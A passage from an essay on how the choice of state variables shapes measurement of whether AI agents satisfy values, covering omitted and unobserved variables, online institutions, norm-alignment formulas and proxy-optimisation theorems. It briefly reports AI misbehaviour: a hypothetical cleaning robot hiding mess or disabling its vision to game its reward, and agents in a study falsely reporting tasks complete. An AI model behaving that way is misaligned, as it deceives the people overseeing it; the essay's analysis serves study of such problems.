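# Defining the System's State When Measuring Whether AI Agents Satisfy Values

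## What a system's state is and why measuring a value depends on it

In computer science and systems theory, a system's state is the set of facts someone has chosen to describe it at one moment. Anyone measuring whether an AI agent satisfies a value such as fairness, privacy or safety has to choose those facts first, because a score can depend only on facts that are included in the state and can be observed.

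Four flatmates value a clean kitchen. To stop arguing about it, they mount a camera above the counter. Every night at 10 p.m., a program counts the dirty things in the picture and sends everyone a score out of ten.

A *value*, here cleanliness, is a standard by which people judge some states or actions better than others. The *state* the flatmates use consists of two *state variables*, the number of dirty dishes in the kitchen and the number of spills on the counter. The *system boundary* separates the system from its surroundings and runs along the kitchen walls. The nightly picture is an *observation*, which usually contains only part of the state (this camera covers only the counter). The program is the *monitor*, which uses observations to check whether the kitchen meets the standard. A person or a fixed procedure could also do this. A *norm* is a rule that permits, requires, forbids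 or charges for an action, such as "whoever cooks washes up before ten". The *value-satisfaction function* is the rule that scores each state by how well it satisfies the value. The flatmates' score is ten minus the number of dirty dishes minus the number of spills.

Noriega and Plaza's *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* defines a value as a mapping from every state of the world to a degree of satisfaction, assuming that the state is observable. It also allows a simpler version in which a state is either acceptable or unacceptable. A more recent formalisation, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses one numerical score per value and lets each agent build its own overall ranking from the scores. Two flatmates can therefore agree exactly on how clean and how quiet the kitchen was each evening, and still disagree about which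 evening was better.

None of these definitions settles which facts belong on the list. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that a system is "not a thing, but a list of variables", which the experimenter chooses to suit some main interest. Pointing at a pendulum does not define a system, because the pendulum also has a temperature, a crystalline structure and bacteria on its surface. The list is too short if the same recorded state can lead to different next states. For example, if a 40 cm pendulum is released from 30 degrees and only its angle is recorded every quarter-second, the readings are 30, 10 and −24 degrees. If it is instead held at 10 degrees and released, the reading a quarter-second later is 3 degrees. The reading after 10 degrees differs because the list omits angular velocity.

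In the kitchen example, the counter might be equally spotless on two nights, with ants appearing the next morning after only one of them. The difference would be crumbs on the floor, which the list leaves out. But the test catches an omission only if it later affects a listed variable. If the floor were sticky and unpleasant but attracted no ants, a list without it would pass the test for years. Ashby wanted lists that predict, and a list can predict the state of the counter perfectly while leaving out half of what the flatmates mean by clean.

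### Three ways to score ten in a dirty kitchen

Suppose the score has been ten all week, but somebody is still unhappy, with good reason. This is *nominal satisfaction*, where the indicator is high but the value behind it isn't satisfied. It can happen in three ways, which need different fixes.

The floor is an *omitted variable*, a fact that matters to the value but is missing from the definition of the state. A flatmate who knew every listed fact exactly would still compute a ten, so a better camera would not change the mark. The floor has to be added to the list of facts that define the state.

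*Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) compared one submitted program with several simple baselines in a simulated ride-sharing service. The submission's average waiting time was slightly better than the strongest baseline's, at 24.1 against 25.5 on the simulation's clock, but its passengers then spent 34.9 in the car, against 12.1 for that baseline. A policy that did nothing had the lowest average waiting time, zero, because it completed no trips and so had no waits to average. These problems are visible only because the organisers also recorded ride times and completed trips.

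*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every breakable thing. One alternative the paper considers is a general penalty for changing the surroundings. That penalty still depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

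At 9:55, somebody shoves four dirty pans into a cupboard. The list includes dirty dishes anywhere in the kitchen, so the true score is six, but the camera shows a bare counter and the monitor reports ten. The pans are an *unobserved variable*, a fact that is part of the state but that the monitor cannot detect. A longer list would not reveal them, so the flatmates need a second instrument or a person who occasionally opens the cupboards. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that could hide mess in a similar way. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can cover the mess or turn off its own vision.

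Without a second camera, the flatmates could still treat what they can't see as unknown instead of assuming it is fine. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) builds this into its definitions. Any unlisted changeable fact counts as false in the full description of a state, but as unknown in the monitor's partial description. A kitchen monitor built this way would report "counter clear, cupboards unknown", which is more accurate than a score of ten.

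In the remaining case, the dirty pans end up with the neighbour across the landing. The kitchen really is clean, even on close inspection, so ten is the correct score for the system as the flatmates defined it. The neighbour's dirty pans are an *outside effect*, a consequence that falls outside the system boundary and so isn't counted. The flatmates could count it by moving the boundary or by giving the neighbour's complaints some weight in the score. They may not be able to do that alone, since the landing isn't theirs, and who gets to set the boundary is a separate dispute.

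Economists would call the pans' effect on the neighbour a negative externality. Amodei and colleagues saw avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding externalities, and noted that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. A neighbour who had asked to borrow the pans, for example, would have no grievance. Effects outside the system also sometimes leave traces inside it. Criado and Such give the example of black-market sales, which the authorities cannot observe directly, although they can observe the money laundering that follows.

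An observer cannot tell from the mess alone which of the three has happened. If the flatmates had written "dirty dishes on the counter" instead of "dirty dishes in the kitchen", the pans in the cupboard would have been an omission, and filming them every night with a second camera would not have changed the mark. This is a good reason to write down the list and the boundary before measuring starts.

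A complete and fully visible list does not guarantee a sound score either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 3. The kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together (3 against 2.5), but a simplified score can rank the pair higher and lead the robot to clean them instead. The error comes from the score's weights, since every room is listed, visible and inside the house.

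### How actions move a system between states

A *transition system* describes how a system can move from one state to another. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a list of possible moves, each of which consists of a starting state, an action and the resulting state. In the kitchen, for example, washing one dish leads from "three dirty dishes" to "two dirty dishes". A path is a series of moves, each starting where the previous one ended. AI researchers often use a similar model, the Markov decision process, which attaches probabilities to the moves.

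Norms can change which state an action leads to. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) illustrates this with income tax. Without the tax, payday takes a person's money from M to M + S, where S is the salary. With a 20% tax, the same action leads to M + 0.8S, a different state. A norm can also add a variable to the state. If the flatmates charge two euros for every pan left out after ten, leaving a pan out leads to a state with two more euros in a jar, so the state now includes the amount in the jar.

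Barez and Torr score a norm by the average change in how preferable the state is, taken over every move on every path the norm allows. Their example is a car with three states: Safe, Unsafe and Accident. Under "always drive slow", the car stays in Safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can move from Safe to Unsafe, which lowers the state's preferability by 0.2, and then to Accident, which lowers it by another 0.4. The average over four possible paths is about −0.22, so "always drive slow" scores higher for safety.

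The three states hold little information, however. The example names efficiency as a second value and suggests scoring it in a similar way, but no state records how far the car has gone. A trip recorded as Safe, Safe, Safe looks the same whether the car reached the next town or only the end of the driveway. The model also gives slow driving a 0.9 chance of keeping the car in Safe but lists no next state for the remaining 0.1.

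### Closed and open settings

The flat is a *closed setting*. Four people have keys, they own the crockery, and they wrote the list and drew the boundary themselves. A hostel kitchen is an *open setting*, which people, agents and services can enter and leave, and whose boundary no single party controls. Guests bring their own pans. A delivery firm leaves boxes in the hall, and the hostel and the guests each consider them the other's responsibility.

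*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) says that early AI agents often ran inside one application whose owner controlled the model, tools, permissions and environment, so the system's boundary was clear. Groups of agents can also be closed in this sense. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes groups inside a single software framework, under central control, whose designers assume that the agents can trust one another. The boundary is harder to draw when one organisation's agent looks for another organisation's agent to do part of the job.

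*Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (2025) gives a narrower, formal definition, in which a system is open if it has external variables and closed if it has none. A modeller can close an open system in the model by allowing those variables to take every possible value. This works only for external variables that somebody has identified, so the model still leaves out any that nobody thought of.

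Patino and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an open setting: agents enter or leave, tasks appear or disappear, and the agents' capabilities or relevant state variables change. The third makes measurement most difficult, because a list of state variables that was correct at first may later become wrong. The organisers built a firefighting track around this third kind of change, with equipment whose range and capacity vary over time, but the track received no entries.

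Enforcement is also harder when agents can come and go. Alechina, Halpern and Kash (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that fines may be impossible to levy where agents can leave and rejoin under a different identity. A hostel guest who owes two euros for a pan can check out and check in again under another name. The hostel therefore needs a state variable that tracks guests' identities, which the flat did not need.

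Many arrangements fall in between, such as an office kitchen whose rules several firms have signed. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly sort deployments of AI agents by who governs them. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

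### Why an agent's actions outrun its operator's records

Definitions of an AI agent vary between fields. Reid and colleagues use a practical definition in which an agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop that plans a step, acts through tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The harness is the software that runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions. The scaffold is further software that supplies tools, memory and other services. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Among other criteria, a system had to be able to change its surroundings, which in practice meant having write access to a computer, so a system that could only converse did not qualify.

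Agents also deal with several parties at once. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents lasting memory, email accounts, a chat server and control of a machine. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, some of whom had no authority over the agent they were addressing. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the system's state contradicted the report. A measurement based only on the agent's report would have been wrong in those cases.

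Most companies were still cautious in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found that they used agents mainly for internal work that a person or program can check, or for tightly limited jobs with customers. Consumers can use agents without going through a company's approval process, and their agents have started to appear as "users" of company services. Most of the products Staufer and colleagues examined don't tell third parties by default that they are AI, so a company's records may list an agent as a human customer.

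The operator, the person or firm that builds and deploys an agent, usually has some log of what it did. *AgentSpy* (2026) explains why the agent's own record of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs is incomplete. The record's smallest entry is a single action, so if the agent runs a helper script that reads through the user's home folder, the record may show only that a script ran. The record also contains only what the agent reports, so its value as evidence depends on the agent's cooperation. *AgentSpy* proposes a tool that records the network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system) of every program the agent runs. The tool cannot record what another company's server does with the data afterwards.

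More detailed traces will not supply facts such as who authorised an action unless someone first decides that those facts are part of the state. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found monitoring or traces clearly present in 37 and partly present in 23. But a record that an agent called an outside service does not show who authorised the call, whether anyone checked the result independently, or what happens if another person disputes the effect.

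Other facts are available only to other people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an "observability gap" around harmful agents, such as one that places scam calls. The company that supplies the model can see the requests to the model and the account behind them, but not the phone calls. An authority investigating the calls can observe the agent, but not the account. Neither can link the calls to the account without the other's records. The operator could log both the requests and the calls, but not how a call harmed the person who answered.

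A good deal of harm can therefore occur even when the log records none and the score of ten was computed correctly. When does a good score on the recorded state show that the agent satisfied the value?

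## Design theory that scores values on an observable state

A good score is evidence that an agent satisfied a value if someone can observe the state and the state contains the facts that determine whether the agent satisfied it. Noriega and Plaza assume that the state of the world is observable and that people can assess the satisfaction of a value through that state. They call these two assumptions the *Objective Stance*.

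Noriega and Plaza use "objective" in a limited sense. Once the people involved agree on what a value means in their case, measuring it should only require looking something up. They don't ask for a mathematical proof that a system respects the value. If a city and its residents agree that sustainability means at most 110 litres of water per person per day, a resident who hates the policy and a mayor who loves it should get the same number from the same records.

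### Sustainability in litres per person

Noriega and Plaza describe a cycle of selecting, embedding and assessing values, and use urban water policy as their example. Designers first select values by listing labels such as sustainability, fairness and efficiency. They also list the stakeholders, including households, water companies, politicians, farmers, climate groups and banks.

To embed a value, designers must first interpret it as something measurable. Sustainability, for example, becomes the goal of reducing average water consumption per person to a set volume. They then need ways to reach that goal, such as requiring water-saving fittings in new homes or subsidising them in old ones. The goal applies to every household, including those that don't care about sustainability.

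The assessment has three parts. Effectiveness is how far the policy meets its goals. Adequacy compares the costs and benefits of the means, which helps to choose between two equally effective policies. Acceptability combines effectiveness and adequacy from the viewpoint of one stakeholder, whose values may differ from those of the policy's designers.

Consumption per person is a sensible indicator, but total consumption determines how fast a reservoir empties. The model behind the example comes from *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents* (Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues, 2021). The simulation started with 300 households, based on data from Barcelona, and ran three scenarios over 15 simulated years. In all three, use per person fell while total use rose, although in one the total fell at first and rose only slightly at the end. The number of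 households grew by about 2.5% a year, or roughly 45% over the run, so the average household would have had to cut its use by about 31% to keep the total constant.

Even "average consumption per person" can be calculated in two ways. In the scenario with larger households, averaging the per-person figures of all households gave 116 litres a day, while dividing total consumption by total population gave 106. The second figure is lower because it gives more weight to larger households, which use less water per person by sharing tasks such as laundry and floor cleaning. A city with a target of at most 110 litres would miss it by the first calculation and meet it by the second.

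The indicator also doesn't measure who can afford the water. The scenario that tripled prices had the largest fall in use per person, but also the highest bills relative to income. In every scenario, some households paid between 5% and 10% of their income for water although they didn't use much of it. Many of them lived in flats and had incomes of €3,000 to €9,000 a year. The model records incomes and bills as part of the state, but a sustainability score based on litres doesn't use them, so fairness needs its own indicator.

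Designers who distrust indicators can instead specify a critical state that the system must always reach or always avoid. For example, a city could require that its reservoir never fall below a fifth of its capacity. This would reveal growth in total use that the per-person average does not show.

The first assumption is much easier to satisfy in a simulation than in a city. Noriega and Plaza's simulation supports the Objective Stance by construction, as they say, because every simulated household's shower time is a number in the program. A real water company usually has a meter reading instead. In a 2024 follow-up, *Assessing urban water demand-side management policies before their implementation*, Vidal Lamolla, Molinos Senante and colleagues simulated 125 combinations of tariffs and nudges and named the lack of good data as a problem they had to overcome. A simulation can help a city compare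 policies, but it can't show that the city will be able to observe the results.

### Online institutions and what happens outside them

An online platform comes closer to satisfying the Objective Stance, because its software can record every action it allows. *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2023) limits the problem to such platforms. In an *online institution*, people and software agents interact only through an interface that enforces the platform's rules. The paper's examples include Uber and Amazon.

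The *world-institution-technology model* divides an online institution into three components. The world component is the part of reality that matters to the activity. The institution component is an abstract model of that part, together with the rules, and the technology component is the data and code that implement them. In a hypothetical concert ticket shop, the world component contains fans, tickets and payments. The institution component includes a rule that nobody may resell a ticket for more than 10% above the printed price, and the technology component includes the code that rejects listings above that limit.

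Suppose Mara's agent sells Tom's agent a ticket with a printed price of £40. The shop allows at most £44, so the agents complete the sale there at that price and use a chat group to arrange another £60 by bank transfer.

Noriega and colleagues require one institutional state that is the same for every participant. In the shop's state, Tom owns seat F12 and paid £44 for it, while the two transactions on his bank statement total £104. Both records are accurate, but a monitor that reads the shop's database will score the sale as fair, and one that reads the bank statement will not. Agents that act in both the shop and the bank no longer share a single state that determines whether the sale was fair.

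The state also has to be a finite set of observable facts, and the £60 isn't one of them. The designers could add a variable for the total price paid anywhere, and the set would still be finite. But the shop can't see private bank transfers, so it couldn't observe that variable.

The theory also requires that only admitted actions and recognised events can change the state. This is a stronger guarantee than a law against overpriced resale, which depends on catching people, because the shop rejects the listing. But the shop's count of overpriced sales will then be zero even if everyone overcharges in the chat group, so the count is not evidence of fair prices.

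*Cohesiveness* requires the three components to match in their actions and events, so that a recognised change in the world also changes the institutional state and the database. Suppose Mara skips the shop and emails Tom the entry code. Tom will sit in the seat while the database still lists Mara as the owner. If the designers included possession of a ticket in the world component, the components no longer match. The £60 creates no mismatch, because the designers left out side payments. A shop can therefore be cohesive even if its world component is too small, just as a list can pass Ashby's test while leaving out the sticky floor.

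*Integrity* has four conditions: only admitted agents get an interface, the interfaces work correctly, nobody can corrupt the data, and only information that the institution requests, admits or emits can cross its boundary. If Tom gives his password to an agent that the shop never admitted, the first condition fails. If the shop did admit the agent, all four can hold while the agent reads a listing, bargains over it in the chat group and returns with a valid offer. The shop emitted the listing and admitted the offer, so nothing improper crossed the boundary, but the shop's rules didn't govern the bargaining. Noriega and colleagues also assume that participants' decisions are hidden from the institution, so the shop can't inspect the agent's reasoning.

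They also require *compatibility* with the laws, technical standards and social practices around the platform. Under this requirement, the shop must follow consumer law, for example, but nobody has to measure how the price cap affects sales elsewhere.

These objections concern uses of the theory beyond its stated scope. Noriega and colleagues call online institutions open because participants come and go, but the platform decides who may enter and which actions count, so it controls its own boundary. In a later chapter, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza call this kind of setting a "closed-world environment". They treat agents "in the wild" separately, adding a risk analysis before deployment and an assessment of actual harm afterwards.

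The chapter also suggests building closed environments around agents. This could work for a hospital that controls all of its own agents, but it would be harder for the ticket shop because Mara has a £60 incentive to let her agent out.

People still have to choose which facts inside the platform represent a value. In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues use an invented example called Easyrider, where software travel agencies buy train tickets and resell them to passengers. Each value has an observable and a threshold. The shop satisfies flexibility if more than 10% of sales happen close to departure, and the railway company gets an adequate return if passengers occupy 60% to 80% of the seats in a carriage. For the company's support of sustainable development, the observable is whether passengers and travel agencies know about the benefits of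 trains, so a good advertising campaign could satisfy this value even if nobody switched from driving to taking the train.

If a score is too low, the designers revisit the earlier steps until the stakeholders are satisfied. They may add a fact that a dissatisfied stakeholder cares about, which remedies an omitted variable. But they may also simplify the measurement or relax the threshold, which can improve the score without changing the trains. People in the towns along the line count as indirect stakeholders and take no part in these decisions. Whether they should is a question for boundary critique, the study of who decides where a system ends.

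### The formula for the alignment of a norm with a value

The average that Barez and Torr computed for the car, over the paths a norm allows, builds on a formula by Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*. Sierra and colleagues write Prf(s, s′) for how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means that the move from s to s′ is an improvement. The alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average over all transitions:

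Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition on every path) ÷ (total number of transitions on those paths)

Since a large system has too many paths to list, Sierra and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of paths of equal length.

They tried this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The state is the two players' total points, and the norms are different taxes on each round's winnings. One tax takes 3 points from a gain of 6, 5 points from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains.

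Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of norms, preferences and available moves. In one combination, the first player always cooperated and the second chose at random. This tax was better aligned than no tax or a flat tax of one third if the first player preferred more equal totals, but it was the least aligned of the three if the first player cared only about personal gain. The states and norms were the same in both cases, so people who see the same state can disagree even about a single value.

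Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that weighting every path equally is a simplification. In the ticket shop, a path that one seller in a thousand would take counts as much as the one nearly all sellers take.

Barez and Torr restate the formula with a small change, which matters when paths differ in length. They first average the preferences within each path and then average the results across paths:

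D(n, v) = (sum over all paths of the average Prf(s, s′) on that path) ÷ (number of paths)

Suppose a norm allows two paths, one with a single step worth +0.4 and the other with four steps worth −0.2 each. Sierra and colleagues' formula gives (0.4 − 0.8) ÷ 5, or −0.08. Barez and Torr's gives (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 2, or +0.1. The norm is therefore misaligned under the first formula but aligned under the second. The formulas give the same result when all paths have the same length, as they do in Sierra and colleagues' samples.

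Barez and Torr list several limits. Their model is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which often isn't true in practice. Listing every path in a large system isn't feasible. The formula has no term for confidence in a preference and no way to track changes in norms and values, and they hadn't tested it on a real case. They suggest extending it to models in which the agent sees only part of the state. Without that extension, the formula relies on the Objective Stance's first assumption.

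Barez and Torr also use two opposite sign conventions for preferences. In one passage, a positive preference means the first state is better, but in their car example, a move from Safe to Unsafe gets a negative number. A programmer who implemented the formula using the first convention would rank "drive fast when safe" above "always drive slow" for safety.

### A cap on ticket resale prices

The ticket shop shows how much the result depends on the boundary. Fairness here is the share of resold tickets that sold for at most 10% above the printed price, and preference is the change in fairness from one state to the next. All the numbers below are invented.

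Before the cap, half of the resales in the shop are fair. A month after the cap starts, 90% are, and the figure stays there because one resale in ten is a hospitality package, which the cap exempts. The fairness score therefore rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and then doesn't change. The cap's alignment with fairness is the average of these two changes, +0.2.

Fans also resell tickets in chat groups. Before the cap, these are mostly friends selling to friends, and fairness is 0.8. Then the sellers who used to overcharge on the shop move in, and it drops to 0.4 and then 0.2. If the state includes both places and fairness is the simple average of the two, the cap's alignment becomes negative:

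| Resales included in the state | Before the cap | After one month | After two months | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Chat groups only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, and since there is only one path, Barez and Torr's version gives the same results. The shop could publish +0.2 in good faith. (Theorems on omitted attributes deal with when pursuing such a partial score makes the omitted part worse.)

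Weighting both places equally is another choice. If the chat groups have a fixed weight w, the alignment is 0.2 − 0.5w, which is positive when w is below 0.4 and negative above that. If the weights reflect the number of resales, the shop needs to know whether more than 40% of them happen in the chat groups, which it can't learn from its own database.

A negative score doesn't prove that the cap was a mistake either. Perhaps overcharging was spreading anyway, and without the cap the combined figure would have gone from 0.65 to 0.55 to 0.45, an alignment of −0.1. Sierra and colleagues compare two norms by subtracting one alignment from the other, and by that measure the cap is 0.05 better than no cap. But to make this comparison, the shop would have to estimate what would have happened without the cap in chat groups it can't observe.

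### Consent, promises and fair procedure

When preference is the change in satisfaction, the states between the first and last cancel out. If the shop's fairness had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first month and then risen to 0.9, the alignment would still be +0.2, even though the first month was bad for fans.

A more basic objection is that some values concern how a result came about, and two very different histories can end in the same state. Mara might willingly sell Tom her ticket for £44, or Tom might guess her password, move the ticket to his account and leave £44 in hers. Either way, Tom ends up with the ticket and Mara with the money. Sierra and colleagues' preference compares two states and does not include the action that connects them, so the sale and the theft get the same score.

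Promises and procedures cause the same trouble. Mara may have promised the ticket to her sister. The shop may have one returned ticket for 500 applicants and either draw a name at random or let an employee pick a friend who applied. If the friend would have won the draw anyway, the list of ticket holders is the same in both cases.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the state doesn't record the order of the players' moves. If both players cooperate and then both defect, each ends with 9 points. Each also ends with 9 if the first player exploits the second and the second then exploits the first. With these payoffs, we can work out from the totals how many times each player defected, but not when, so we can't tell who defected first.

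The obvious reply is to put the relevant history into the state. The definition of a state allows this, and ordinary records already do it, since "Tom owns seat F12" is partly a fact about an earlier purchase. The shop could add "Mara agreed to the sale" or "the winner came from a random draw". Easyrider does something similar for accountability, using a list of transaction reports as the observable. In the extreme case, the state contains everything that has happened so far, so any value that depends on recorded history becomes a function of the state.

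I think this reply works logically, but it can require many more states. After ten rounds of the dilemma without taxes, there are 121 possible pairs of totals, because each player can have defected between zero and ten times, but 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. Designers could instead add only who defected first, which has four possible answers (the first player, the second, both at once or neither) and gives at most 484 states. But they would have to know in advance which part of the history will matter. If somebody later asks whether a player apologised by cooperating after a defection, the state won't have recorded that.

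Someone also has to record the history as it happens. A camera installed today can show whether the kitchen is clean now, but a shop can't go back and observe whether Mara consented last March. It might have a record that someone clicked "I agree", but her agent could have clicked it. Detailed records also reduce privacy, which Easyrider's passengers value alongside accountability.

Another option is to judge a whole path instead of the state at its end. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) does this for water distribution, with equity as the value, and uses learning algorithms to search for admissible paths. Judging the path fits values such as fair procedure better, but a monitor still needs a record of it.

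For some procedures, designers can inspect the rule itself. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza allow people to assess alignment from a system's specification as well as its performance, and treat scoring a state as an optional refinement. An auditor could read the code for the ticket draw and confirm that every applicant has an equal chance, without scoring any result. The auditor would also have to check that the shop ran that code and that nobody could get a ticket by another route. These checks are feasible inside an online institution, but an audit of the draw would not cover what agents arrange in the chat group.

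Adding history to the state answers only part of the objection. Suppose the shop has promised never to cancel a valid ticket, but cancelling one honest fan's ticket would stop a seller from breaking promises to two other people. A score that counts broken promises favours the cancellation, because it results in one broken promise rather than two. Many people would say the shop should keep its own promise anyway. Sierra and colleagues explicitly assume that outcomes determine the worth of a value, and Noriega and colleagues describe part of their method as a weak form of consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right.

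Sierra and colleagues' tools allow a partial answer, because preferences in their model belong to a particular agent. The shop can therefore treat breaking its own promise as worse than failing to stop somebody else from breaking two. It can also treat having broken its promise as a critical state to avoid no matter what. The state then has to record who made each promise and who broke it.

Enough additions of this kind make the second assumption of the Objective Stance almost impossible to refute, because a state that may contain anything can support a score for nearly any value. But they also make the first assumption harder to satisfy, since the shop would now have to observe Mara's consent, her promise to her sister and the £60 in the chat group.

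## Mathematical models of attributes the objective leaves out

No shop can record every promise and side payment, so an agent working for a shop will pursue a score that leaves some of them out. An incomplete score may mislead the people who read it. When an agent works to raise the score, whatever the score omits can also get worse, because the agent can take time, money or space away from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this happens.

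In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine changes the world for that person. The person's *utility*, U, and a *constraint function*, C, both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C is at most zero, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine gets an *objective* that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it keeps changing the state, by any feasible route, until the objective is as high as possible.

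### A recommender that counts two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in their objective.

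The example starts with high diversity and well-being but has no starting numbers or floor. Suppose that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the objective is the sum of the first two. One possible route is:

| State | Objective | Sum of omitted attributes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
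| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |

The objective rises throughout, while utility climbs to 20, the highest possible total, and then falls below where it started. A trial that ended at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have shown a fivefold gain in the objective, and users would have agreed that the site was better overall. Neither result would show that diversity and well-being were safe, since each had already dropped from 7 to 5. The tradeoff is worst between the third row and the fourth, where the objective gains 0.14 and utility loses 1.86.

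An omission doesn't always leave people worse off than before. If the objective also counted diversity, the system would end at (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), with a utility of 17.32, which is above 16 but below 20. From a poor start such as (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, even the two-attribute objective raises utility.

### What the two theorems require

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it counts. If the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose the recommender has settled while diversity is still above 0. Lowering diversity slightly would free attention that the system could use to raise revenue. The objective would then rise, so the system had not reached its maximum.

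Having every omitted attribute at its floor may still be acceptable, as the start at (2, 2, 2, 2) shows. Theorem 2 therefore deals with utility. It uses the term *u-costly* for optimisation that is certain to bring utility down to some level u or lower. Under the theorem, two statements are equivalent:

- For every level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least u is compact.
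- For every level u, every objective of this kind and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute makes optimisation u-costly.

Compactness here means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the state stays feasible and at least as good as u. The test does not take the floors into account.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the machine's objective is x alone. The machine starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6. If the minimum value of y is 0, it ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. If the minimum is −10, it ends near (4.32, −10), where utility is −5.68. Since x can never exceed about 4.32, lowering the minimum further can make the final utility arbitrarily low.

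The proof that compactness leads to harm considers the set of states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest objective score. From that state, if an omitted attribute is above its floor, the machine can lower it slightly and raise a counted one, which gives a higher score than any state in the set. A machine that keeps raising its objective will eventually pass the set's best score, and from then on utility must be below u. Conversely, if the set isn't compact, some attribute can grow without limit while utility keeps returning to u or more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an objective that leads the machine along that path.

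The paper presents the recommender as an instance of Theorem 2, but it doesn't quite fit. The constraint has to increase with every attribute, but this one squares them, so −3 uses as much attention as 3. With a floor of −10, the system would still leave diversity and well-being at 0, because pushing them lower would use attention instead of freeing it. Utility would end at 14.14 however low the floor was. With the floor at 0, the constraint behaves as Theorem 1 requires and the figures in the table are correct.

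### When the result is worse than the starting point

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because Theorem 2 only shows that there would be harm if some floor were low enough. In the two-attribute example, compactness holds, but a machine that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends with a utility of 4.25, a slight improvement. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If an S-shaped curve rescales x + y to between 0 and 1, compactness fails even though the ranking of states and the machine's route stay the same.

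Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the machine then can't end at a best state. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor. The machine then ends in a worse state than it started in.

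Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender doesn't satisfy it, because a state with well-being at 0 can have a utility of 17.32, above the starting utility of 16. Yet the system still ends at a lower utility than it started with, 14.14. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that the starting state have higher utility than every state in which all the omitted attributes are at their minimum values.

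Neth also measures how much utility is lost by using a partial objective. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best possible utility minus the utility the machine ends with, here 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. The *actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus the utility the machine ends with, here 16 − 14.14 = 1.86. The designers should find and pursue true utility if doing so would use up less than 5.86 units of utility. All these results concern the long run, and none shows how fast utility falls.

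### Objectives that count every attribute

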